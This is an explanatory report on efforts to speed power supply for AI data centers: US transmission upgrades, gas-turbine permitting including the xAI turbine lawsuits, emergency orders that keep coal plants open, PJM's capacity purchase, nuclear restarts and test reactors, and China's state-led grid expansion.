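Reconductoring means replacing a power line's wires with ones that sag less when hot and can carry more current, usually on the same towers. The utility already has the route, so it avoids the slowest part of a project like SunZia. If a utility started in January 2027 and spent a year on design and ordering and two years replacing the wires, the extra capacity would arrive at the end of 2029.

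A 2024 report by the University of California, Berkeley, and the think tank GridLab found that wide use of advanced wires could quadruple the pace at which the US adds transmission capacity by 2035, as St. John notes. The increase is so large partly because the current pace is slow. Advanced wires add little capacity to many very long lines, where voltage and stability limit the power before heat does. On shorter lines, a transformer already at capacity at one end can cancel the gain.

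BAAJA's NEPA exclusion for reconductoring saves time only where a line crosses federal land or the project needs another federal decision.

Dynamic line ratings take less construction than new lines. Utilities commonly set the limit on how much power a line can carry for hot, still weather and keep to it on milder days. With sensors and weather data, the operator can raise the limit when wind or cold air cools the wire. The gain is smallest on hot, still days, when air conditioning pushes up demand. Dynamic ratings may therefore help a data center with non-firm service, which could have its power cut for fewer hours, more than one that needs guaranteed power at the summer peak.

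The September bill required investor-owned utilities to use advanced technologies, including the best available wires, on all new lines, and to upgrade existing lines where the benefits exceed the costs. Utilities can start without waiting for FERC's rule, but one that waits until December 2027 and then takes three years to upgrade a line will finish at the end of 2030.

### Speed to Power and federal money for upgrades

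The Energy Department launched its Speed to Power program in September 2025 to speed up large power plant and transmission projects. The department first asked companies which projects could move sooner with federal money or authority. A month later, it guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to a subsidiary of American Electric Power, a large utility, to rebuild or replace the wires on about 5,000 miles of transmission lines in five states.

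The department has also awarded $1.9 billion to advanced transmission projects, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Transmission*. The award and the loan together equal less than 0.4% of the more than $1 trillion that utilities expect to spend on grid upgrades through 2030. Federal money can still matter if it persuades a utility already planning to replace old wires to install better ones.

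Executive Order 14421, which President Trump issued in August 2026, could also slow these upgrades. It lets the energy secretary block foreign-made grid equipment that poses an "undue risk" to national security and order utilities to remove equipment already installed. The department has until 24 December to publish the rules. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association warned that supply chains for many products were already near "a breaking point". If the rules exclude major suppliers, a utility with the money and permission to upgrade a line could still have to wait for parts.

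## Getting power plants running sooner

PJM's auctions have already failed to secure enough capacity. The US government has tried to get more electricity from power plants within a few years by easing air permits for gas turbines, ordering old plants to stay open and pressing PJM to buy new capacity. It has also made wind and solar farms harder to build, although they supply much of the country's new capacity.

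### How a gas plant gets an air permit

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The Clean Air Act therefore requires a permit under a program called New Source Review, which state and local agencies mostly run. The type of permit depends on the plant's potential emissions, which usually means what it would release if it ran at full power all year:

tons a year = megawatts × 8,760 hours × pounds per megawatt-hour ÷ 2,000.

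Where the air meets national standards, a plant with simple gas turbines counts as a "major source" if it would emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The threshold is lower where the air is already polluted. The developer of a major source must install the best available controls, model the plant's effect on local air and wait through a public comment period. The permitting agency has a year to decide once the application is complete. Minor sources go through a simpler state process.

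Suppose a turbine emits half a pound of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. A 100 MW plant could then emit 219 tons a year, just under the threshold, and a 1 GW plant could emit 2,190 tons. If the larger plant's developer adds equipment that removes 90% of these emissions and accepts a binding limit, the plant's total also falls to 219 tons. Better controls can therefore shorten the permit step, provided no other pollutant exceeds its own threshold.

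### Building before the permit arrives

Developers of major sources of air pollution have had to wait for a permit before starting most construction. In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed letting them build parts that emit nothing, such as foundations, wiring and pipes, before they get the permit, according to *EPA Data Center Permits Raise Local Concerns* (Waters, 2026). The proposal was not yet final in mid-September.

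The time saved depends on when the turbines arrive. In this example, the permit takes 12 months, the groundwork takes 8, and installing the turbines takes 6.

| | Turbines ready when needed | Turbines arrive in month 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwork after the permit | 12 + 8 + 6 = 26 months | 42 + 6 = 48 months |
| Groundwork during the permit review | 12 + 6 = 18 months | 42 + 6 = 48 months |

Starting early saves 8 months for a developer who already has turbines, but no time for one still waiting for a factory to deliver them. It also carries risk, because the agency can still refuse the permit or demand a different design. Residents worry that officials will find it harder to refuse a plant whose foundations are already in the ground.

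A second proposal, from July, covers minor sources. It would let states decide whether to notify the public and allow 30 days for comments, which federal rules now require. *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026) reported more than 4,200 comments on the proposal, which was still not final in early October. The change would probably save a project a month or two. But *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (ABC News, 2026) pointed out that people could find it harder to learn about a data center planned nearby.

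In July, EPA (2026) issued guidance, already in effect, that the Acid Rain Program does not apply to power plants with no connection to the public grid. The program mainly targets sulfur dioxide, and natural gas contains little sulfur, so the guidance spares developers some monitoring and paperwork but probably saves them little time. A plant that later connects to the grid could lose the exemption.

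### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX, did not at first have air permits for the trailer-mounted turbines at its first Memphis data center, on the theory that temporary units didn't need any. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines at the site. That July the county health department issued a permit for 15.

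By then xAI was planning Colossus 2, which gets much of its power from turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators approved 41 permanent turbines there in March 2026. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over turbines that it said xAI had installed and run without the required permits. Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* reports that there were dozens of them. The plaintiffs put the site's emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Their nitrogen oxide figure is more than 20 times the 250-ton threshold.

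The Justice Department sided with xAI and asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the NAACP could not sue if the government objected (Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). The judge refused in October, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). To try to pause the case, xAI also told a federal appeals court that the military relies on its Grok models for targeting.

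On 30 October the judge rejected xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but the ruling weakens the argument that a turbine on a trailer can run without a permit.

xAI took the permit off its critical path by not waiting for one. A fine might not make that a bad decision. The maximum civil penalty under the Clean Air Act was about $124,000 a day for each violation in 2025. If a court counted 30 turbines separately for a whole year, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion. Using the previous assumption that a 1 GW campus costs its owner $10 billion a year, that is less than two months of idle time. An order to switch the turbines off would hurt far more. Other developers may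 also have less appetite for the risk, especially if their lenders want to see a permit.

### Emergency orders that keep old plants open

An existing plant already has a grid connection and turbines, so the government can add to supply by preventing it from closing. Since May 2025 the Energy Department has done this under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order plants to run in wartime or an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of generation. An order that overrides environmental limits lasts at most 90 days, but the department can renew it.

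Utility Dive reported that the department had never before ordered plants to stay open past their retirement dates. By April 2026, its orders covered six plants with about 4.4 GW of capacity, according to the trade magazine POWER (2026). A seventh, the 465 MW Stanton unit in Florida, brought the total to about 4.9 GW in June.

The plants have produced little electricity. Utility Dive compared their output with previous years, using data from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency.

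| Plant | Capacity | Use under the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell, Michigan | 1,560 MW | 46% of potential output, down from 66% |
| Schahfer, Indiana | 847 MW | 17%, down from 24% |
| Eddystone, Pennsylvania | 760 MW | 0.5%, about the same as before |
| Centralia, Washington | 730 MW | none by late April 2026 |
| Craig, Colorado | 446 MW | about two weeks in April 2026 |
| Culley, Indiana | 103 MW | 14%, down from 22% |

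Excluding Eddystone, the plants generated 1.5 million megawatt-hours in the first quarter of 2026, an average of about 0.7 GW. The orders can be useful even when output is low, because a plant that runs for only a few days can still prevent a blackout, which is why PJM supported the Eddystone order. But a plant has to work when the grid needs it, and several of these are in poor repair because their owners had stopped investing in them. Schahfer's two units were offline for repairs in the spring. Culley's owner estimated that its unit needed up to $20.5 million of work and 14 weeks out of service, and asked the department to let the unit close.

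### What the orders cost, and what the court decided

By mid-May 2026 the orders had cost customers at least $300 million, rising by more than $30 million a month, according to IEEFA, a research group that favors a move away from coal. The Campbell plant accounts for most of this. In *Unpacking the Cost of 202(c) Orders*, Wannier, Baskin and colleagues (2026) estimated its cost at about $605,000 a day after electricity sales. They work for the Sierra Club, which is challenging the orders in court, but they took the figure from the owner's financial filings.

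That comes to about $388 a day for each megawatt of rated capacity. If Campbell earned the 84% credit that PJM gives coal plants, the cost would be about $462 a day per dependable megawatt. PJM is offering up to $555 for new capacity, so keeping an old plant is not obviously a bad deal where capacity is short. But Michigan's regulators and the Midwest grid operator had approved Campbell's closure after finding that its replacements would be reliable and cheaper. Customers are therefore paying for both the old plant and the new supply.

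The Energy Department argues that the region will need both. It cited a survey that projected a Midwest shortfall of 1.4 GW in 2027 and 8.2 GW by 2030. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this use of emergency powers in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The judges held that section 202(c) covers a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the department "in particular, as opposed to by the states". States are responsible for planning for a shortage several years away.

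The court canceled an earlier Campbell order, but the plant stayed open. The Department of Energy issued a seventh order on 13 November, which runs until 12 February 2027 (Department of Energy, *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders*, 2026). Campbell's owner has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant running (Walton, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, 2026). A group of states led by West Virginia has asked the full court to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). Washington State is challenging the Centralia order in another appeals court, and two of Craig's owners are fighting the order for that plant.

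A data center developer can't rely on a plant whose permission to run expires every three months. The orders may help a region get through a difficult summer or winter, but a utility needs something more permanent to promise firm service for 15 years.

The department has also issued many shorter orders under section 202(c), closer to how earlier governments used the section. In October 2026, for example, it authorized PJM to call on backup generators for four days as a last resort in a grid emergency. Similar orders in January and May specifically covered generators at data centers. These orders can free up grid power within hours, but they don't provide the year-round supply that a new campus needs.

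### PJM's plan to buy new capacity

In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states asked PJM to secure new power plants and charge the cost to the data centers that needed them. PJM's normal auctions pay for one year of capacity at a time, so a developer who borrows for decades to build a plant can't be sure what the plant will earn after that year.

PJM proposed a one-time purchase with contracts of up to 15 years. It would pay an average of no more than $555 per megawatt per day, according to PJM (2026). Suppose a company builds a 1 GW gas plant, which PJM would count as 780 MW of dependable capacity. At the maximum average price, it would receive

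780 MW × $555 × 365 days ≈ $158 million a year,

or about $2.4 billion over 15 years, in addition to what it earned from selling electricity. Lenders can count on that income, so the contract removes a financing delay. It doesn't supply a turbine or a grid connection.

PJM filed the plan with FERC in the summer and intended to take bids from 30 September to 21 October. On 29 September FERC accepted most of it but suspended it for five months, mainly because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost. FERC's chairman called the situation a "mess" (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026). The Energy Department backed FERC and urged PJM to make large new users pay for the plants and equipment they need (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

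PJM filed a revised version on 29 October, and FERC still has to approve it. Bidding would run from 1 to 28 March 2027, and PJM would announce the winners on 10 May.

The purchase is meant to fill a shortfall of 6,831 MW for the year that begins in June 2028, less than 13 months after that announcement. A company that ordered a turbine on the day it won and waited 42 months, as in the earlier example, would receive it in November 2030. The projects that can start in time will mostly be batteries, upgrades to existing plants, and new plants whose developers already have equipment. If FERC had accepted the first version in full, PJM could have chosen winners about five months sooner, but a plant with a 42-month wait for its turbine would still have missed 2028.

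Before choosing winners, PJM will recalculate the shortfall and subtract any capacity that data centers have secured through private contracts. If the target fell to the 630 MW that Jefferies thought possible, the purchase would pay for less than one large gas plant. A smaller target would be good news if the demand had been speculative. But Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM also expects data center demand to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038. A one-time purchase for a single year would do little to meet that growth.

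### Most new capacity is solar and batteries

While new gas plants wait for turbines, developers are adding other sources. In February 2026 the EIA reported that developers had added 53 GW of large-scale capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, including 27 GW of solar and 15 GW of batteries. They planned to add about 86 GW in 2026.

These figures overstate how much the new plants can supply at peak demand. The table adjusts the 2026 plans using PJM's credits for each source and an assumed 50% credit for batteries.

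| Source | Planned for 2026 | Credit | Dependable capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 13% | 5.6 GW |
| Batteries | 24 GW | 50% | 12 GW |
| Wind | 11.8 GW | 34% | 4 GW |
| Gas | 6.3 GW | 78% | 4.9 GW |

By this rough measure, 86 GW of new capacity provides less than 27 GW at the peak. Gas is 7% of the rated capacity but nearly a fifth of the peak supply, though most of that supply still comes from solar, wind and batteries. Batteries would count for less in a shortage that lasted for days. Some of the planned projects will also be late. A year earlier, the EIA expected 63 GW for 2025, but developers finished 53 GW.

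### Federal limits on wind and solar

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump paused federal approvals for wind projects. The pause held up projects until a federal judge struck it down that December. In July 2025, the Interior Department also began requiring its secretary's office to review decisions on wind and solar projects. The reviews directly affect projects on federal land and can delay those on private land that need a federal wildlife permit or consultation.

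The government has also stopped projects that already had their permits. In December 2025 the Interior Department halted construction of five offshore wind farms, citing national security. One was the 2.6 GW Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind project, which will supply the utility that serves much of Northern Virginia's data center market. Courts let work on all five resume by early February 2026. The interruptions were short, but they made lending to future projects riskier. BAAJA's permit protections are meant to reduce that risk.

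### Shorter tax credits and higher tariffs

A tax law signed on 4 July 2025 shortened the availability of federal tax credits for wind and solar. To qualify, projects that started construction within a year of the signing generally have about four years to finish, and those that started later must be running by the end of 2027.

The law may therefore have little effect on supply before 2030, and could bring some of it forward. Developers had a strong reason to start by July 2026, and a project that started just before that deadline generally has until the end of 2030 to finish and still get the credit. A developer who starts in December 2026 has only about 13 months. A solar farm with its equipment and grid connection ready can be finished in that time, but one just starting the connection process, which typically takes years, cannot. Developers can still build without the credit if customers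 pay more for the electricity, and data center companies can afford to pay more than most customers can.

Battery projects that start construction by the end of 2033 can still get the tax credit, but new limits on Chinese parts make it harder to claim. The tariff on most Chinese lithium-ion batteries for grid storage rose from 7.5% to 25% in January 2026. If imported batteries make up half of a project's cost, the increase raises the total by nearly 9%. A data center short of power would probably pay the extra. The limits on Chinese parts could delay projects more, because a developer who wants the credit may have to wait for batteries made outside China.

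## Government support for nuclear power

Unlike solar panels and batteries, a nuclear plant can run through a shortage that lasts for days. The US government is backing four ways to get more nuclear electricity. Restarting closed reactors and raising the output of running ones could add about 3 to 5 GW by the end of 2030. New reactors get most of the federal money but will add very little by then.

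| Route | Earliest credible date | Possible by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting closed reactors | early 2027 | 2.2 GW |
| Raising output at running reactors | in stages from now to 2032 | 1 to 2.8 GW |
| Building large reactors | mid-2030s | none |
| Building small or advanced reactors | 2030 or 2031 | 0 to 0.4 GW |

### The four orders of May 2025

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power on 23 May 2025. He aims to expand US nuclear capacity from 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050.

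| Subject of the order | Main instruction | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | decide on new reactors within 18 months | applies to each application |
| Reactor testing | get at least three test reactors to a self-sustaining reaction | 4 July 2026 |
| Nuclear industry | add 5 GW at existing plants and have ten large reactors under construction | 2030 |
| National security | run a reactor at an Energy Department site, with AI data centers among the intended users, and another at an Army base | November 2027 and September 2028 |

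The first order requires the NRC, which licenses commercial reactors, to set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and one year for decisions on keeping old ones running. Only an applicant's failures can extend these deadlines. The order enforces them by capping the hourly fees the NRC can charge for a review. The NRC must still refuse a design it finds unsafe.

The NRC had already come close to that pace. In December 2025, it finished its safety evaluation for TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming about 18 months after accepting the application. TerraPower had applied only to build the plant and needs a second license to run it.

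### Restarting closed reactors

To restart a closed nuclear plant, its owner has to restore the operating license, repair old equipment, train staff, load fuel and test the safety systems. Three US plants are going through this process. Most other closed reactors are already partly dismantled, so few more can be restarted.

Palisades, an 805 MW plant in Michigan, is the furthest along toward restarting. Holtec took it over in 2022 to dismantle it, then decided to restart it with a federal loan guarantee of $1.52 billion. The NRC returned the plant to operating status in August 2025, and Holtec hoped to have it running by the end of that year.

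*Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the plant was still not running on 30 November 2026. Holtec had loaded the fuel, but first it had to have a special machine built to retrieve a fuel assembly that tilted over in September. The company must now complete the remaining work, test the controls, heat and pressurize the coolant, start the chain reaction, connect the generator and raise the power in steps. *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (Carmody and Smith, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had predicted a restart as early as the end of November, but early 2027 now seems a safer guess. The main license approvals came more than a year ago, so repairs and testing have determined the schedule since then.

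The Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island unit 1, should return 835 MW to the grid in 2027. Microsoft has agreed to buy its output for 20 years. The owner, Constellation, says the work is ahead of schedule. The NRC finished its environmental review in September and found no significant impact, but Constellation had also asked for an exemption and three license amendments, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

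Crane also needed a grid connection. FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). This could save Crane a long wait for grid upgrades. But if the Philadelphia plant was still selling that capacity to PJM, the region's dependable supply will grow by much less than Crane's 835 MW.

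The federal government lent Constellation $1 billion for Crane in 2025, about a year after the company announced the restart. The loan lowers the cost of a project that was already going ahead, so it probably saved little time. Palisades had no technology company backing it, so federal money probably mattered more there.

In Iowa, NextEra plans to restart Duane Arnold, a plant of just over 600 MW, in early 2029 and sell power to Google. If all three plants return on time, they will add about 2.2 GW.

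### More output from running reactors

Owners can also increase the electricity a running reactor produces, a change the industry calls an uprate. They replace turbines, steam generators or control systems, usually while the plant is shut down for refueling. The NRC must approve any increase in the heat the reactor produces. A more efficient turbine can raise the electrical output without increasing the heat.

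In March 2026 the Energy Department set a target of 5 GW of additional nuclear capacity by 2029, half of it by the end of 2027. The target counts restarts, uprates and longer operating lives, according to World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026). Extending an old reactor's life preserves existing supply without adding to it. If extensions are excluded and restarts provide 2.2 GW, uprates would have to provide the other 2.8 GW.

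The goal of 5 GW of uprates by the end of the decade looks ambitious. Google has agreed to support 890 MW of uprates at 11 Constellation reactors, but the last of it may not arrive until the end of 2032. Google expects all its restart and uprate agreements to supply nearly a quarter of the 5 GW by the end of the decade (Corio, 2026, *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*). Half of that 1.2 GW or so comes from restarting Duane Arnold, which leaves roughly 0.6 GW of uprates. Projects for other customers could bring the national total of uprates to 1 GW by then.

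In October the department offered Constellation a loan of up to $5 billion for uprates at eight plants, which would add nearly 1.1 GW. The offer is conditional, and Constellation has not made a final decision on every project. Much of this capacity probably overlaps with the 1,080 MW the company already planned under its agreements with Google and Amazon, so adding the two figures would probably double-count some capacity.

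Those agreements involve an investment of more than $7 billion, or about $6.5 billion per gigawatt. That is expensive, but only about half the cost per gigawatt of the most recent large US reactors.

### Ten large reactors, with parts ordered early

In June 2026 the Energy Department offered $17.5 billion in loans toward ten Westinghouse AP1000 reactors, which would supply 1.1 GW each and 11 GW in total. The department wants all ten under construction by 2030 and expects the first power in the mid-2030s (McDermott and Daly, 2026, *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*).

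The loans would pay for the parts that take longest to make, such as reactor vessels, turbines and generators. Few factories can make the heaviest pieces, so utilities must order them years ahead (World Nuclear News, *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain*, 2026). The Department of Energy (2026) estimates that early orders could bring the reactors forward by up to three years.

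If the parts take 48 months and the license takes 18, a utility that waits for the license before ordering the parts needs 66 months. A utility that orders them on the day it applies for the license needs 48 months, and a faster license would save it no time.

The loans cover five sites with two reactors each. At each site, Westinghouse and a utility must put in $500 million apiece before they can borrow up to $3.5 billion. Seven utilities and energy companies have signed letters of intent, but the department had not chosen the five sites when it announced the loans.

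The $4.5 billion available per site is far less than a plant costs, so someone must still agree to finance the rest and bear the risk of overruns. A separate federal partnership with Westinghouse's owners, announced in 2025, aims for at least $80 billion of new reactors. At the per-reactor cost of the last two AP1000s, $80 billion would pay for about five.

Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that such loans let each administration favor its preferred energy sources. He wanted the government to remove barriers and let companies build plants that could compete in the market. Wright called the risk to taxpayers very low and expected large orders to create the suppliers and skilled workforce that earlier projects lacked.

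### What Vogtle shows about licensing

Supporters of faster reviews often blame licensing for slow nuclear construction. The best test of this claim is Vogtle units 3 and 4, two AP1000 reactors in Georgia. They are the only large reactors that US companies have started and finished in recent decades.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| License review | March 2008 to February 2012 | 3 years 11 months |
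| From license to operation, unit 3 | February 2012 to July 2023 | 11 years 5 months |
| From license to operation, unit 4 | February 2012 to April 2024 | 12 years 2 months |

An 18-month limit would have saved at most 29 months, and probably less, because the NRC let the owners begin some of the work in 2009. Unit 3 opened seven years late, and nearly all of that delay came after the NRC issued the license. The cost of the two units rose from an estimate of $14 billion to more than $30 billion, or over $13 billion per gigawatt.

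The builders started before the detailed design was complete, and factory-made sections arrived late or with defects. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. Wright blames bad planning, supply problems and COVID-19, but COVID-19 can't explain the early delays, since unit 3 was already four years late when the pandemic began.

Two similar reactors in South Carolina received licenses in March 2012. Their owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Other companies got licenses for AP1000s in Florida and South Carolina but never started building them.

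Regulation added some delay during construction. In 2012, for example, steel reinforcement in Vogtle 3's foundation did not match the licensed design, and the owners needed a license amendment before they could pour the concrete. Safety rules also affect construction costs. But a deadline for the first license does little to reduce these delays or costs. If a reactor started construction in 2030 and took as long as Vogtle 3 did after receiving its license, it would open in 2041.

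### What the test reactors achieved by 4 July

The reactor testing order created a pilot program in which the Energy Department, instead of the NRC, authorizes test reactors. The order set a goal of having three reach criticality by July 4, 2026.

In a reactor, splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Engineers compare one generation of these reactions with the next:

k = number of atoms split in one generation ÷ number split in the generation before.

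When k equals 1, the reactor is critical, meaning the reaction sustains itself at a steady rate. That rate can be so low that the reactor produces almost no heat.

Four reactors met the deadline. Antares's Mark-0, Valar Atomics' Ward 250 and Deployable Energy's Unity reached criticality in June, and Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X followed on 4 July, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Aalo achieved a chain reaction eight months after breaking ground, which shows that a company can build a small test reactor quickly if it has fuel and an authorization.

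Mark-0, Ward 250 and Aalo-X were tested at "zero power", so the tests provide little evidence about whether the designs can make electricity reliably. A commercial plant must remove intense heat, drive a turbine for months at a time and shut down safely when something fails. It also needs an NRC license, a grid connection or a customer on site, and a price that someone will pay. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) cites experts who say small reactors could be years from supplying much electricity.

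The first commercial plants come from companies that started earlier. Kairos Power plans to supply 50 MW to the Tennessee grid by 2030 under an agreement with Google. TerraPower's 345 MW plant in Wyoming is due in 2030 or 2031, but World Nuclear News reported that the contractor Bechtel left the project in September 2026. If both plants opened on time, they would add about 0.4 GW.

### Fuel for the new reactors

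Existing US reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, meaning 5% of it is the type that splits easily. Many advanced designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5% and 20%. HALEU lets a small reactor run longer between refuelings, but only Russia has sold it on a commercial scale.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, TerraPower lost its supply of Russian enriched uranium and delayed its reactor by at least two years. Licensing reform could not have prevented this. Existing reactors also depend on Russia, though less heavily. A 2024 law bans Russian enriched uranium, with waivers until the end of 2027.

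In January 2026 the Energy Department awarded $2.7 billion to three companies to expand enrichment in the United States. The national security order also set aside at least 20 metric tons of government HALEU for private projects. Federal stocks can supply test reactors and a few early power plants, but dozens of commercial reactors would need new enrichment plants. Antares signed a multi-year HALEU contract with the enrichment company Centrus in September.

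### The dispute over faster safety reviews

Critics worry more about pressure on the regulators who must meet the 18-month limit than about the limit itself. The NRC order puts the commission's rules under White House review. Three weeks after signing it, President Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said his removal violated the law and long-standing precedent. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, warned that the orders would weaken independent oversight and put the public at risk.

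The order also tells the NRC to reconsider the assumption that even a very small dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. Supporters say this assumption leads to costly protection against doses too small to matter. In 2021, the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the assumption, citing the advice of scientific bodies.

Another concern is that the Energy Department both promotes the pilot program's reactors and decides whether they are safe. Congress created the NRC in 1974 to separate those two jobs. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had rewritten its internal safety rules for the program without public notice, cutting hundreds of pages of security requirements and loosening protections for groundwater.

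The department replies that it has overseen research reactors for decades and that the new authorization route speeds up innovation. The hazard is also much lower in a zero-power test, which creates very little radioactive waste. That argument weakens as reactors run at higher power and closer to towns. Palisades, a full-size commercial plant, already raises safety questions. Combs (2026), in *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year*, noted criticism of the restart on safety grounds. Corrosion had damaged tubes in the plant's steam generators, and Holtec repaired the tubes rather than replacing the generators.

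Developers too have reason to want a credible regulator, because a serious accident at a US plant could delay the industry by far more time than an 18-month limit would save. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its entire reactor fleet, and many of those reactors stayed closed for more than a decade.

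## China's state-directed power expansion

China approved ten new nuclear reactors in 2025, according to Sxcoal's *China's 2025 energy supply reaps best results of the 14th FYP, NEA*. The US government hopes to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030. China builds most other kinds of power plant on a similar scale, often before any customer has asked for the electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes this buildout as China's edge over the United States in AI. But China's largest AI data centers have only about a tenth of the computing capacity of the largest US one, because Chinese companies can't get enough good chips.

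### How the state builds ahead of demand

The central government sets energy goals in five-year plans, and the latest covers 2026 to 2030. State-owned companies do most of the building. State Grid runs the grid in most of the country, China Southern Power Grid runs it in the south, and a few large state generators own many of the power plants.

| Tool | How it works | Delay it shortens |
|---|---|---|
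| Five-year plans | Officials forecast demand and plan plants and lines years ahead | Waiting for a customer before planning |
| State generators and grid companies | Managers carry out the plan even where profits are low | Deciding whether to invest |
| State-bank credit | Government-owned banks lend cheaply to projects in the plan | Raising money |
| Central approval of very-high-voltage lines | The national planning agency approves the main lines between provinces | Disputes over routes |
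| Provincial targets | Each province must use a minimum share of renewable power | Finding buyers for power from elsewhere |

A province can still bargain over how much electricity it takes from a new transmission line and at what price, but it is much less able to block the route than a US state is. The government also plans wind and solar farms in large batches. The first batch is running, and Sxcoal reports that the next two should add 50 GW.

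In the first section's example, a US developer waited 48 months for a grid connection and 42 for a turbine. If the state has already built the plant and the line, both waits might fall to 6 months. Suppose the permit also takes 6 months. With chips available in 12 months, the data center starts after

max(6, 6, 6, 12) = 12 months.

If the developer has to wait 36 months for the chips, it can't start until then, and the new power plant needs other customers in the meantime.

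### What China added in 2025

China added about 550 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to China Electricity Council figures reported by Ding, Sun and Yang (2026) at the state broadcaster. Data on total generation come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The US figures come from the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) and its generation data.

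| 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rated capacity added | about 550 GW | 53 GW |
| Total generation | 10,575 TWh | 4,430 TWh |
| Growth in generation | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| That growth as average output | about 55 GW | about 14 GW |

China added ten times as much rated capacity as the United States, but its electricity generation grew by only four times as much. The capacity figures are also counted differently, since the US figure leaves out small rooftop solar systems and includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

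China's 550 GW of new capacity came with only 55 GW of extra average output, partly because 80% of it was wind and solar. Many of the new plants also ran for only part of the year, and as they started up, coal plants ran less. The last column of the next table shows how much electricity each source produced as a share of what it could have produced at full power all year:

share = energy generated ÷ (average capacity during the year × 8,760 hours).

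| Source | Capacity, end of 2025 | Energy generated | Share of full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, mostly coal | 1,539 GW | 6,327 TWh | 48% |
| Solar | 1,202 GW | 1,173 TWh | 13% |
| Wind | 640 GW | 1,128 TWh | 22% |
| Hydropower | 448 GW | 1,462 TWh | 38% |
| Nuclear | 62 GW | 485 TWh | 90% |

Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's generating capacity but supplied 22% of its electricity, according to the State Council (2026). A data center that runs day and night needs another power source when wind and solar fall short, and in China that is usually coal.

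China's power capacity had reached 4,160 GW by the end of October 2026, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026).

China also invested 639.5 billion yuan (about $90 billion) in its grid in 2025. Ding and colleagues report that it completed 47,529 km of lines at 220 kilovolts or more and sent 998 TWh between regions, over 9% of the electricity it generated. According to *China Power-Grid Investments Surge to Record $574 Billion*, State Grid plans to invest about 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, and to raise transmission between provinces and regions by 30%. Total investment by all grid companies should exceed 5 trillion yuan (roughly $720 billion), according to Global Transmission's *China's power grid investment to exceed CNY5 trillion under 15th Five-Year Plan*.

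US utilities expect to spend even more, over $1 trillion through 2030, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why the United States builds so few long transmission lines.

### Moving computing to the power

Much of China's best wind, sun and coal is in the north and west, while most of its people and companies are in the east. Transmission lines from west to east can carry 340 GW, according to China Services Info's *China records historic green power shift*. Since 2022 the government has also moved some electricity demand west through its "East Data, West Computing" program. The program has eight national computing hubs, including Inner Mongolia, which China Daily describes as a place to store and process data from the eastern cities.

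The program works because fiber-optic cable is much cheaper to build than a power line. Inner Mongolia was one of five provinces that each had net electricity exports of over 100 TWh in 2025. A data center there can use some of that power without waiting for a new line to the coast. Training suits remote sites because no user is waiting for an answer.

Inner Mongolia has signed AI computing projects worth around $27 billion, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek reportedly plans a roughly 1 GW site in Ulanqab, part of which could open in late 2027 or early 2028.

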